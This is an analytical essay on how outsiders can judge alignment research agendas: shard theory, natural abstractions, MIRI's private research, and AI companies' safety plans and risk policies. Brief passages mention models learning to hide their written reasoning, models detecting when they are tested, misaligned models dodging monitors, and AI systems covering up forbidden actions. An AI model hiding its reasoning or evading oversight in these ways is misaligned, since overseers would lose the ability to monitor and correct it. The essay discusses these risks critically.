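Two independent readers can make the same mistake. Many readers of Christiano mistook iterated amplification for repeated imitation, and two of them might well have written matching summaries. Agreement between readers also cannot show that a claim is true, that its proponents still hold it, or that they have no others in private.

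A claim may appear on only one list for reasons other than vagueness. Lang left several claims out of his "final cut" because he wanted to finish the article, and he mentioned them at the end. One of them, that shard theory outlines a solution to the diamond problem, is close to Chan's thesis 7. The conflict over bids is better evidence of vagueness, because both authors addressed the question and gave different answers. Turner and Pope could have settled it quickly by marking each claim on the two lists as theirs or not.

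### A correction and a prize

Chan's post also described rival theories, and Steve Byrnes objected to how it presented his. Byrnes models the brain as a large learning system working alongside a small, mostly inborn steering system. Chan had contrasted this with shard theory, in which evolution supplies only rewards, learning algorithms and a few reactions to stimuli. Byrnes replied that he more or less agreed with that view. He thought the facial and bodily reactions of disgust were inborn, but that people learn the concept of disgust and most of what disgusts them. Chan added a note to the post saying that his claim had been imprecise and linking to the reply. A critic who relied on the original wording would have exaggerated the difference between the two theories.

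Soares, who had argued against Turner's diamond plan, offered Chan $3,000 for the post. He said he might give $1,000 to $10,000 for other good summaries of research agendas, but warned people not to count on it, since he would notice them only haphazardly. He also suggested improvements, and Chan adopted one by moving the nine theses to the top. Another was to list the "security assumptions", the conditions a plan depends on, such as the AI being unable to tell confidently whether it is still in training. The summary at the top of Chan's post has no such list, so a critic would still have to work those assumptions out.

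### Why Turner stopped explaining

In 2023 a commenter told Turner it was a bad sign that someone outside his team had written the clearest and most precise summary of the theory. Turner agreed that it needed more precision. He called his hypothesis a set of "somewhat illegible intuitions" but said people could still check the predictions he drew from it. His team had studied a network trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top-right corner. Turner predicted that in new mazes the network would sometimes head for the cheese and sometimes for the corner. He later counted the results as evidence that real systems develop several shards for different situations.

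Pope continued to explain the theory in a long interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) in June 2023. Critics then had another source to check, which was six months newer than Chan's list.

Turner later explained why he had written so little more about shard theory. A critic had complained that it was not even a hypothesis, and that its advocates ignored the most interesting question, how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Turner answered that he had more to write, but "got stuck and burned out before I could get past the 101-level content". He was tired of hearing that everyone already knew that content, often from people who did not seem to understand it, and felt that he was failing to get many of his intuitions across. Theory also seemed less urgent to him when he had yet to confirm some of his basic suspicions by experiment. He mentions LessWrong's review of posts from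 2022, which began in December 2023, so he probably wrote the comment at least a year after Chan's summary.

Another reader offered to interview Turner and anyone he recommended, then try to write the introductory material for him. This would have saved Turner most of the writing, but he would still have had to explain the theory again.

### Shard theory in 2025 and 2026

Turner and Alex Cloud still mentor Team Shard, which mostly does experiments, in the programme now called MATS. Turner's page for applicants includes a testimonial from a researcher who worked there on "recontextualization", a way to discourage models from exploiting loopholes in a task without rewriting the task. Longterm Wiki's *Turner has expressed reservations* preserves the contents list of his research page from March 2026. The page is chronological, and shard theory appears third of seven topics, with a section that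 looks back on it. Later topics include steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity.

Chan and Lang later reviewed natural abstractions with Erik Jenner. Chan's list, meanwhile, has come to serve as the statement of shard theory. In March 2026 a forum user asked, in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* (2026), whether the theory held up now that models write out some of their reasoning. The user began with Chan's nine theses, which were more than three years old. One commenter thought that the theory describes current language models fairly well, but does not rule out that more intelligent ones will learn to maximise something, or to pursue reward itself.

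The person who asked had once argued against shard theory on the grounds that a more agentic shard would eventually take control. This claim is thesis 5 on Chan's list. They now wondered whether it had ever been a criticism, and whether the theory was supposed to hold after the agentic shards had taken control.

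## How much of an agenda exists only in its proponents' heads?

Turner told critics that he had unpublished models of shards, but they could not find out what the models contained. More is public about what John Wentworth left out of his posts on natural abstractions. In 2023, two sets of critics published what they had learned from questioning him at length.

### A gear and a long series of posts

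In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth proposes that good abstractions consist of information that appears in many places. His example is the speed of a gear spinning in a gearbox. Anyone can estimate the speed from any small patch of the gear's metal, and can then predict how every other patch moves. The exact jitter of a single atom leaves no usable trace on the far side of the gear.

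According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, many different minds will settle on roughly the same summaries of the world. If AI systems do so, researchers should find recognisable human concepts inside them. In the best case, human values would be among those concepts, and much of alignment would consist of getting the AI to pursue them.

Wentworth developed the idea over several years in posts that each added a small piece. He stated most of the definitions, theorems and proofs informally, so readers could easily mistake a conjecture for a result. In the post about the gear, for example, he calls it "basically proven" that a summary much smaller than the system can carry all the information that matters far away. But in the next sentence he lists the size of the summary among the things he has not yet addressed.

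His main support was a result he called the Telephone Theorem. Information about one part of a system passes outward through a chain of layers. No layer can contain more information about the starting point than the layer before it, so the amount can only fall or stay level. It cannot fall below zero, so it must eventually level off. What remains far away is whatever the layers keep passing on almost intact. But the theorem also allows every layer to copy the previous one exactly, which would make the "summary" as large as the original, so it cannot show that summaries are small.

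Wentworth also wrote that surviving information travels through "deterministic constraints", quantities that are equal from one layer to the next. He warned in his original post on the theorem that the equality might never hold exactly. A later project update summarised the theorem without this warning, so anyone who started there would have learned a stronger result than the one he had.

### What Wentworth told his reviewers

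In 2023, Lawrence Chan and Leon Lang, who had each listed the claims of shard theory, joined Erik Jenner to divide Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis into nine claims. Earlier accounts seldom mentioned one of these, that the abstractions minds use are roughly discrete. A mind could in principle track only a blend of a gear's speed and temperature, such as the speed squared times the temperature. Minds that used different blends could draw on the same redundant information and still not share a concept.

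The reviewers met Wentworth to check that they had understood him, and showed him a draft. They still warned readers that they might have misunderstood some of his views. He told them several things that a reader of the posts could not have known:

- He was less confident in his mathematical definitions of redundancy than in most of the other claims.
- A proof he had mentioned in his 2022 research plan was wrong, and he now put an 80% chance on the whole statement being false.
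- He had a new version of the Telephone Theorem that did not need a chain of layers, but he had not published it.

All of this would be easy to write down. A critic who relied on the 2022 plan would have thought Wentworth had a proof, when Wentworth knew that the proof had failed.

The reviewers recommended an interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), as an alternative to reading the posts. A grant evaluator considering Wentworth's funding application also asked him directly, and published the conversation as *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda* so that others could learn from it.

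The review criticized the theory on fairly technical grounds, including that Wentworth's results concerned how much information two minds share but not how each one stores it. Suppose one mind holds a scrambled version of what another knows, and unscrambling it would take longer than the age of the universe. In information theory they have the same information, but neither could use it to understand the other.

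The results also depended on how one divides a system into variables. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, the position of either reveals which side the other is on. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead, and the redundancy can disappear in that description. The theorems also dealt with infinite distances, whereas people care about a gear's speed from a few feet away.

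The reviewers also worried about the lack of experiments. In April, September and December 2021, Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running some soon. Almost two years after he announced the project, there had still been no major test, although he had originally developed the theory to test the hypothesis.

### Three kinds of reply

Wentworth fully conceded the points about scrambled information and infinite limits. He said he had been "a bit overexcited" when he called the claim about small summaries basically proven. He had assumed from his experience of physics that deterministic constraints would be low-dimensional, but he now thought this was arguably false in general.

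Some of his replies referred to work that readers could not see. He had spent the past month mainly on how minds encode abstractions, and finite cases had been a major focus for about two months. The previous summer he had run some fairly simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits. These replies gave critics a reason to wait but could not yet count as answers to their objections.

Wentworth also said he had many pieces of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, but that they were not "externally legible", meaning that outsiders could not readily see or assess them. He was more optimistic than the reviewers that a theory of abstraction would speed up the rest of alignment research, but did not think the case for this should be clear to others yet. A critic can accept that this explains why he kept going and still be no more confident in the hypothesis.

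Wentworth gave an ordinary argument about the choice of variables, which Jenner could answer. Wentworth thought that the local structure of physics strongly favours one way of dividing up the world, so nobody would sensibly combine the states of five distant patches of space into one variable. Jenner replied that physicists use centres of mass, which combine many particles, and that a long series of overlapping local changes of description can add up to one that involves many variables.

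### Motivations that take failure to understand

The reviewers found it plausible that a theory of agents and their values needs a theory of abstraction. People value high-level things like music and apples, not arrangements of particles, so a definition of "values" has to refer to such things. But the reviewers were not sure about starting with abstraction. They pointed out that people can do a lot of useful probability without measure theory, its rigorous foundation.

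Wentworth answered that the need would become clear only to people who had spent a long time "trying and failing" to solve such problems. This could be true, because someone who has watched ten definitions of agency fail for the same reason has seen a pattern that someone who reads only the eleventh has not.

But the argument is hard for outsiders to test. If someone tries for a year and doesn't come to see abstraction as the bottleneck, a proponent can say that person hasn't failed often enough. People who don't see it may also move to other problems, leaving mostly believers among those with long experience.

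A proponent could still write down much of that experience by listing attempted definitions and where each one failed. Wentworth had done this on a small scale in a fictional dialogue about defining values. With a longer list, readers could check whether the failures had a common cause, even if they didn't find it as compelling as he did.

Nate Soares is a useful test case because he had the experience Wentworth described. He had independently arrived at much the same hope at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and tried to pursue it, without success. He agreed with Wentworth that the direction was worth pursuing, which is some evidence that experience does make the motivation clearer, but he was unimpressed by Wentworth's technical results.

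### The case against formalising early

Wentworth defended his informal style by saying that researchers should add formality only when it is the right kind. He knew that the theory would have to handle finite systems but did not yet know how. A rigorous proof for the infinite case would have taken effort and might have become useless once he found the right definitions, so he gave sketches only as precise as he expected to remain valid. He thought academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend, which somewhat hinders finding out what is true.

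Jenner was sympathetic, and the review had advised people to work on the conceptual gaps before formalising the existing results further. But most of the posts had given him the impression that a large part of the theory was finished, and he had not realised that Wentworth saw the proofs as provisional sketches. Jenner also thought that more precision would help Wentworth reach true results faster, and guessed that the style of the posts would work for very few people in the long run.

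Wentworth partly conceded the point. He admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts, and said that it is hard to be both precise and readable. Jenner suggested that someone with a different style of thinking might write a second account of each piece of research.

Wentworth's argument is a good reason not to polish a proof that may be thrown away, but a much weaker reason to leave the status of a claim unclear. He could have marked each statement as proved, sketched or guessed without settling on any formalism, and much of what the reviewers had to work out was the status of his claims. He did label the post about the gear as aiming for "physics-level rigor" and warned of subtle errors in its proofs, but readers cannot tell from a general warning at the top which of the later claims depend on the risky steps.

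He had also hoped that a mathematician would clean up the treatment of limits in that post, but nobody had by the time of the review. Chan and Lang were the first to write full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and another of his results, about a year and a half after he published them.

Looking back, Jenner still thought the review was a very good summary and critique, and he was proud of its list of claims. He was less sure that it had been useful. It was meant partly for junior researchers who were too optimistic about the agenda's progress, and people now seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less. He also wished the review had conveyed its authors' overall impression more clearly. In the comments he and Wentworth had hardly seemed to disagree, yet he still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than his own view.

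### Thirty-six hours of questions

Soares and Wentworth arranged to share a flight across the United States. Mishaps stretched the journey to about 36 hours, which Soares says he spent pestering Wentworth about his research, and they continued the discussion online. Soares could make little sense of the verbal explanations, so he concentrated on one theorem.

It concerns an infinite set of random variables, X₁, X₂ and so on. Choose one at random, discard its value, and draw a new value that fits the current values of all the others. Repeat this until the distribution settles. Let F(X) be everything about the starting values that the process preserves. Then take any infinite sequence of distinct variables from the set, numbered σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and any quantity f(X) that has finite entropy (roughly, one that takes a finite amount of information to specify). The theorem is that

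I(f(X); Xσₖ, Xσₖ₊₁, … | F(X)) → 0 as k → ∞.

Here I is mutual information, the amount you learn about one thing by knowing another. Once you know F(X), you learn almost nothing more about f(X) from variables far enough along the sequence. If the variables were windows, F(X) might contain what windows have in common, and you would learn nothing more about the window in front of you from a remote one.

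Soares tried a sequence that repeats a single variable forever as a counterexample, and Wentworth said that the variables must not repeat. Soares asked whether the theorem then required infinitely many variables, and Wentworth said yes. Soares objected that "there are only finitely many windows" and found a case in which the information in the infinite limit differed from the limit of the finite approximations, so a reader could not assume that the theorem was nearly true of a large finite collection.

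The restriction was stated openly. The statement Soares was working from begins with an infinite set and requires the variables to be distinct. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, Wentworth gives a slightly different version, about endless nested layers, and says he will consider "infinitely large models". He adds that the order of the limits matters, and that he will mostly ignore the problem.

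He works through a finite example in which someone measures a stick N times, with a typical error of σ, then repeatedly resamples its length and the measurements. After T rounds, the average has drifted by about σ√(2T/N). With 100 measurements and an error of 1 cm, it drifts about 1.4 cm in 100 rounds and 14 cm in 10,000. The original length is preserved indefinitely only if the number of measurements is infinite.

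Soares learned from the conversation how much the condition mattered. Physicists often treat a gas as infinite because the answer is almost the same for a very large finite one, and Wentworth had written that he expected his results to "accurately predict reality in practice", so it was reasonable to assume the infinity was a similar convenience. One more sentence in the post, stating that Wentworth had no useful version for finite systems, would have spared Soares much of the questioning.

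Soares also found a gap in another of Wentworth's theorems that Wentworth had not noticed. The theorem assumes that a small summary can capture everything one's observations reveal about the information that distant parts of a system share. Wentworth had thought it was enough for the shared information to be small. Soares pointed out that the summary must be small too, and that assuming so comes close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was "a great big gap" and said he kept forgetting to distinguish the two. Critics who had assumed he had an unpublished answer would have been wrong.

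Readers disagreed about whether Wentworth had oversold his results. One reader, who asked him about his progress every month or two, always heard that the mathematics was tentative and did not feel misled at all, but allowed that someone who relied on the posts might get a different impression. Soares had heard similar caveats in person and still thought the results were oversold. He had considered a kinder reading, that Wentworth meant the mathematics only to be suggestive, but Wentworth rejected that reading when he saw the draft and supplied a quotation. Wentworth later said that the conversations took place when his confidence in the mathematics was at a peak.

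### Finite systems, 2024 to 2026

Wentworth and David Lorell then rebuilt the theory around natural latents. A latent is a variable that a mind uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. It is natural if the observations are independent of one another once you know it, and if you can work it out from any one of them. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Every large chunk of the gas has the same temperature, and given that temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are independent.

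*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* (2024) constructs an approximate natural latent by resampling every variable once, all at the same time, whereas the earlier method needed an endless series of steps. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) then proves a theorem for finitely many observations, with explicit allowances for error.

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latents. Bob's latent accounts for every connection between two observations, so it must contain all the information they share. If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from either observation alone, so it consists of shared information. Bob's latent must therefore determine hers, whatever else it contains. If her latent is only approximately natural, a bounded amount of uncertainty about it may remain. They also proved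 the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee.

One of their examples is a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. Unless the bias is very close to one half, both batches will almost certainly have the same median, so either batch nearly determines the median. By the theorem, the bias must nearly determine it too. The example is small but finite, and a reader can calculate the error.

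The new theory deals with the finite case but not with all of the critics' objections. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent does not always exist, so someone still has to show that one exists for windows. The theorem guarantees that a translation from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not that anyone could compute it in a reasonable time. The choice of variables is now covered by an explicit assumption that Alice and Bob can agree on some way to divide what they observe. A critic can now challenge that assumption without first working out whether the agenda needs it.

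They also define their terms more carefully now. The post *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* defines "approximately determined" by the remaining entropy, and warns in a footnote that other senses of the phrase may not follow from this one.

Outsiders have been able to work from these written versions. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* translates two versions of the main theorem into standard information theory. In August 2025 Wentworth and Lorell published a further proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and expected to base most of their later work on it. Within about two months Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that one of its steps was invalid. *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 2025) credits them with the discovery and proves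 a version of the faulty step for a different measure of error. Wentworth and Lorell had written out the argument in enough detail for others to find the mistake, which is a point in favour of Jenner's view of precision.

### Skill or unwritten claims?

In Collins's terms, most of what Chan, Lang, Jenner and Soares drew out of Wentworth was relational tacit knowledge, the kind that is easy to put into words. It included a failed proof, an 80% estimate, the importance of an infinite limit and a gap between two assumptions. He could have added each to a post in a sentence or two as soon as he knew it.

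This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because critics can only report what a proponent managed to tell them. If Wentworth also had a skill he could not explain, it would hardly show up in an account of their conversations.

Wentworth's sense of which formalism was right is the best candidate for a part of the agenda that existed only in his head. In 2023 he could not say what a good treatment of finite systems would look like, yet he was confident enough to put off formalising the infinite one. The theorem he and Lorell published two years later is simpler than the one Soares struggled with, and it covers finite cases. That is some evidence that his judgement was sound, although persistence and a good collaborator might explain the result equally well. Outsiders can assess this sort of judgement by its results without acquiring it themselves, but those results may take years.

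Writing everything down does not always produce understanding either. In August 2026, after about a month of work with language models, Lorell proved the theorem whose earlier proof had failed, and the proof-checking program Lean verified every step. According to the theorem, if a latent contains some irrelevant noise and its errors add up to ε, there is also a latent without the noise whose errors add up to at most 1771ε. If ε is 0.001 bits, the bound is about 1.8 bits, more than a yes-or-no variable can hold. Contributors later reduced the constant to 96.

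Lorell declined to write out the original proof in prose or explain where the number 1771 came from. He said he had not gone over the proof's internals very carefully, and he hopes a simpler proof will show why the theorem is true.

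## What can outsiders know about unpublished alignment plans in institutes and AI companies?

Critics learned what Wentworth had left out of his posts because he answered their questions at length. Some organisations have a policy of keeping their research private, and their staff may not be free to answer such questions.

### MIRI's private research

The nonprofit institute MIRI published its first research agenda in 2014. MIRI's Nate Soares (2018) later announced in *2018 update our new research directions* that the institute would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them. It would usually release them only when it expected a specific benefit to safety.

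Soares described the work in outline but said MIRI would not share the technical details any time soon. MIRI's aim was "deconfusion", his word for making it possible to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. Some of its new projects looked for a method that would be transparent from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI also planned experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into software. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic.

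One of Soares's reasons was that a better theory of alignment might also help people build more capable AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic gives an upper and a lower bound for every result, which makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats on its own, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. He thought MIRI should spread its ideas widely if they turned out to be like interval arithmetic, but that publishing them might do harm if they were more like probability theory. He also thought it very hard to predict which other ideas an insight would lead to.

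This worry also affected how MIRI's researchers thought. Some of them, including Soares, noticed that they held back from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing said would be shared outside. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and consider its dangers later, before publishing it.

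Explaining early work also took time, and Soares doubted that it would help anyone much. He compared MIRI's results to Michael Faraday's notes. Faraday discovered a great deal about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams to pass on his intuitions. Most scientists could ignore the notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into a few equations.

Soares added that people who tried to infer MIRI's motivations from its papers often deeply misunderstood those motivations, and he concluded that these people weren't getting much out of his explanations. But this could equally be a reason to explain more, since he admitted in a footnote that MIRI's senior staff had never been particularly good at explaining what they were doing and why. A clearer account might have helped the same readers a lot.

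Soares expected the policy to make it harder for MIRI to hire, get feedback from other scientists and speed up their work. He also expected donors to find it harder to judge whether the research deserved their support. He planned to offset some of the hiring problem and was not very worried about doing less to help other researchers, but he thought MIRI would probably bear the full effect of the remaining problems.

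Critics could still dispute much of what Soares wrote, such as the claim that systems built like today's would be too opaque to align. They could also judge MIRI by earlier results such as logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. But they could not tell whether the new projects were working. Soares conceded that the case for those projects rested mostly on abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations.

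Donors had the same difficulty. They read in MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) that research had "continued apace", which could describe either progress towards a result or work on a dead end.

### A promising agenda that outsiders could not read

In a 2021 forum discussion, one researcher complained that MIRI dismissed almost everyone else's work but had done less than most to justify its own. Someone from MIRI replied that parts of the complaint were plainly false, including the claim that MIRI had contempt for experiments. A third participant did not particularly agree with the complaint but was not surprised that someone could honestly believe it, given how MIRI looked from outside. This participant listed the research they knew MIRI had done, but knew little more about its private programme than that it had involved Haskell programmers. Soares had announced more than that in 2018.

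The researcher who complained also gave examples of promising work elsewhere in the field. Readers could look up most of them, including Wentworth's natural abstractions. Another example was Evan Hubinger's search for properties that developers could check during training to avoid deceptive models. The researcher said Hubinger had a full research agenda that was not yet public.

Hubinger worked at MIRI, but he announced when he joined that his research would stay public by default. So the agenda was probably unpublished because he hadn't finished writing it, not because MIRI wanted it kept secret. Readers who doubted that it was promising could study his earlier posts, but they had to rely on the judgement of the person recommending it for the agenda itself.

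### What AI companies have published

AI companies publish far more than MIRI did under its 2018 policy, but little of it explains how they intend to align systems much more capable than today's. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, grades nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a useful guide to these documents. Its staff looked for published strategies for keeping control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches human abilities in every area. They found many relevant documents but no explicit strategy from any of the nine.

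Google DeepMind has perhaps come closest. In April 2025 its safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a detailed report on preventing severe harm from systems about as good as the top 1% of skilled adults. The team names four sources of risk (misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks) and concentrates on technical measures against the first two. To counter misalignment, it proposes that developers try to make the model itself safe and also put security measures around it in case that fails.

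Before deploying a model, developers would write a safety case, a structured argument based on evidence. They could argue that the model isn't capable of the harm in question, or that their controls would catch it if it misbehaved. This plan is specific enough to criticize. For example, a critic could ask how the developers would test their controls on a model that can tell when it is being tested.

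Part of Google DeepMind's research changed direction within eight months, when Nanda and colleagues announced that their team was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Anyone who wants to know the company's current plan has to read the report and the announcement together and work out what still applies.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is a set of principles, such as using several layers of defence and preferring methods that keep working as models improve. It also records one change in OpenAI's thinking, from seeing AGI as a single transformative moment to expecting continuous progress.

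In its answers to the institute's survey, OpenAI also listed safety teams and projects, including one on automating alignment research and another on scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. But the list doesn't show which projects OpenAI is counting on, or what it would do if they failed.

OpenAI thinks developers should be cautious about rewarding or penalising a model for the reasoning it writes out, because the model may learn to hide what it is thinking. It told the institute that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised the reasoning of some released models to a limited extent. It said it had fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. Critics can now dispute that finding, and they know that developers can break this precaution by accident.

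Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three possible futures, depending on how hard alignment turns out to be, and six lines of research. In a 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the goal of having interpretability tools by 2027 that "reliably detect most model problems". The same year, Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman argued in *Putting up Bumpers* for continuous testing and overlapping safeguards. A reader could combine these three texts into a plan, but it would be the reader's own reconstruction.

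Anthropic argues more systematically about the models it has already built. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents the case about misalignment in high-stakes settings as eight numbered claims. Claim 3 is that severe misalignment that is unknown to Anthropic and affects a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It is supported by four narrower claims, each of which is only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

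A critic can therefore ask whether the four are independent enough to justify the stronger conclusion. If each one independently halved the odds of hidden misalignment, together they would divide the odds by 16, but if all four relied on the same tests, they might do little more than halve them.

xAI published a draft *Risk Management Framework* in February 2025 and a fuller version in August. It contains numerical thresholds for a few serious risks, but the institute found no strategy for aligning AGI and no sign of further progress on one. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it has an internal strategy but has not published it.

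The Index does not cover Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024 after leaving OpenAI. The institute mainly selects companies that have deployed the most capable models. A company that releases nothing could therefore work on superintelligence for years without getting a grade.

### Risk policies are easier to follow

Several companies also publish a policy on what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. These policies are not research plans, but the companies number the versions, so outsiders can see what has changed.

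Google DeepMind wrote in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework that it "would put on hold further deployment or development" in some circumstances. In the second version, its response "may involve" doing so. The third version and its April 2026 update contain no such commitment. The company's chief executive has said that he would support a pause, but AI leaders who say this generally mean one that their competitors would have to join, so his remark does not restore the commitment.

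Anthropic made a similar change to its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2023 it promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In 2026 it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, arguing that strong measures by one company could be counterproductive if its competitors carried on. It now commits to delaying development as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead.

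Anthropic (2026) lists each version on its policy page, with the date it took effect and a marked-up comparison with the previous one. The institute's reviewers still worked from version 3.2, which took effect on 29 April 2026, although version 3.3 had replaced it on 26 May, a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the Index on 7 July, and version 3.4 took effect the next day. Nobody could have spotted the delay if the documents had been undated.

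### Desired behaviour and how to get it

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* calls the spec a "public description of how we want our models to behave". OpenAI reorganised the spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave, which is easy to mistake for a plan to align them. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new version, models should support people's attempts to correct them or shut them down, and should report any evidence of misalignment. A research plan would have to explain how training will produce such a model, and how developers could distinguish it from one that behaves well only while they are watching.

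凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Reuters, says OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully follow the new version of its Model Spec and is exploring new training methods. Outsiders can use the Model Spec to criticize the values OpenAI has chosen, but they need to know about the training methods to judge whether OpenAI can train a model to hold those values.

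However, outsiders can easily make precise criticisms of the Model Spec as a description of behaviour. OpenAI dates each version and publishes a list of changes. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, compared the new and old versions and published his criticisms within five days. He found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI had moved a rule about controlling side effects to a level where users can override it, and had removed a section telling models to love humanity. OpenAI described the removal as deleting guidance on style, but he objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

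### A research team explains its change of plan

In the December 2026 research update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey gives reasons why the team has moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. One is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. People who monitor a model by reading what it writes may therefore miss more, so the team wants to inspect the model's internal activity directly.

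Another reason is that AI systems have seriously misbehaved. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability researchers may be able to tell them.

Critics can accept these facts and still reject the conclusion, for example by arguing that nobody can trust a monitor of a model's internal activity without a fairly complete account of how the model works. They know which position they are arguing against and when the team announced it. On an undated page about the team, Anthropic describes the same change as "an evolving approach", with early work on mapping mechanisms and more recent work on applying the team's methods to real models. The two descriptions are compatible, but someone who found only the undated page couldn't tell when the team had changed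 course.

### How the AI Safety Index grades these plans

The Future of Life Institute sorts 37 indicators into six categories and asks seven outside experts to assign grades. Alignment plans belong to the category called existential safety, which has four indicators:

- the company's published strategy for catastrophic risks;
- how it monitors and controls the models it uses internally;
- its technical safety research;
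- its support for safety researchers outside the company.

| Company | Closest thing to an alignment plan | Existential safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | *Core Views on AI Safety* and two later essays | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | *How we think about safety and alignment* | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | D | C |
| Z.ai | An internal strategy, unpublished | F | D− |
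| xAI | None found | F | F |

(Elsewhere in the Index, OpenAI's overall grade appears as C+. Its score of 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ requires, so the C is probably right.)

Existential safety was the weakest category across the industry, and the other four companies also got an F in it. Ideally, the institute wants companies to have detailed agendas that are "highly likely to solve the core alignment and control problems" very soon. A company could publish years of serious research and still fall well short of this standard, and probably no one could meet it today.

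The grades also don't measure the plans alone. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did better than the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers, so the small difference between a D+ and a D is weak evidence of whose plan is better. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much the plans affected the grades.

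The institute concedes that it is difficult to distinguish poor transparency from poor strategy. Z.ai, for example, may have an excellent internal strategy or a very thin one, but it got the same F as companies for which the institute found no strategy. That is reasonable if the grade measures what the public can rely on, but it doesn't show how well Z.ai has prepared. The institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, because it cannot check them independently.

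The experts had no explicit strategy to assess, so they partly had to infer what the companies were relying on. One of them criticised "interpretability as a primary technical safety strategy" because "detection is not prevention". This is a serious objection to any company that plans to find problems inside its models but does not know how to fix them. Anthropic could reply that interpretability is only one of several overlapping safeguards, as Bowman proposed, and the expert could answer that Amodei had given interpretability a much larger role. Anthropic could settle this by stating how much it expects from each method.

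### Which reasons for secrecy are good ones?

The danger of speeding up AI development is a good reason to withhold some technical results. MIRI's argument goes further, because it applies to any idea whose consequences nobody can yet foresee, which includes most new ideas. A researcher who accepts it may have to keep nearly everything private for years, during which other people can't build on the work or point out its mistakes. Outsiders could find the mistake in Wentworth and Lorell's proof only because they had published it.

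Security is a good reason to withhold details of safeguards. A company that published exactly what its monitors look for would help attackers, and perhaps a misaligned model, avoid detection. Commercial secrecy is harder to defend for safety methods, since other companies could use them to make their own models safer. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reserve the right to leave proprietary information out of their safety disclosures.

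Lack of time is a good reason for a small team not to polish its notes for publication, but a weaker one for a large company that already publishes long risk reports and could add a few pages on its plans for more capable systems.

These reasons mostly concern technical details. A critic can do a lot with less detailed information, such as the problem a company is trying to solve, the assumptions it relies on, and the approaches it has given up. Lindsey could explain why a whole team had changed direction without giving attackers or competitors much useful information.

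Companies can also let outsiders judge results while keeping the method private. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding at least as many ways round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays for such discoveries. It had "a technical path in mind" and moderate confidence of success by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the original wording of the goal next to the outcome. Anthropic reported that it met the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. It judged its own success, but readers can check the result against the target it had set, whereas MIRI's donors had no comparable target.

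When details have to stay private, a company can show them to a few outsiders. Under version 3.2 of its policy, Anthropic must in some cases give an external reviewer a copy of its risk report with only legally necessary redactions. The reviewer assesses the quality of the analysis, notes any disagreements, and considers whether Anthropic was right to withhold the information missing from the public version. The rule applies only to highly capable models, and only when the public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic's own leadership and governing bodies decide whether the public version omits such information.

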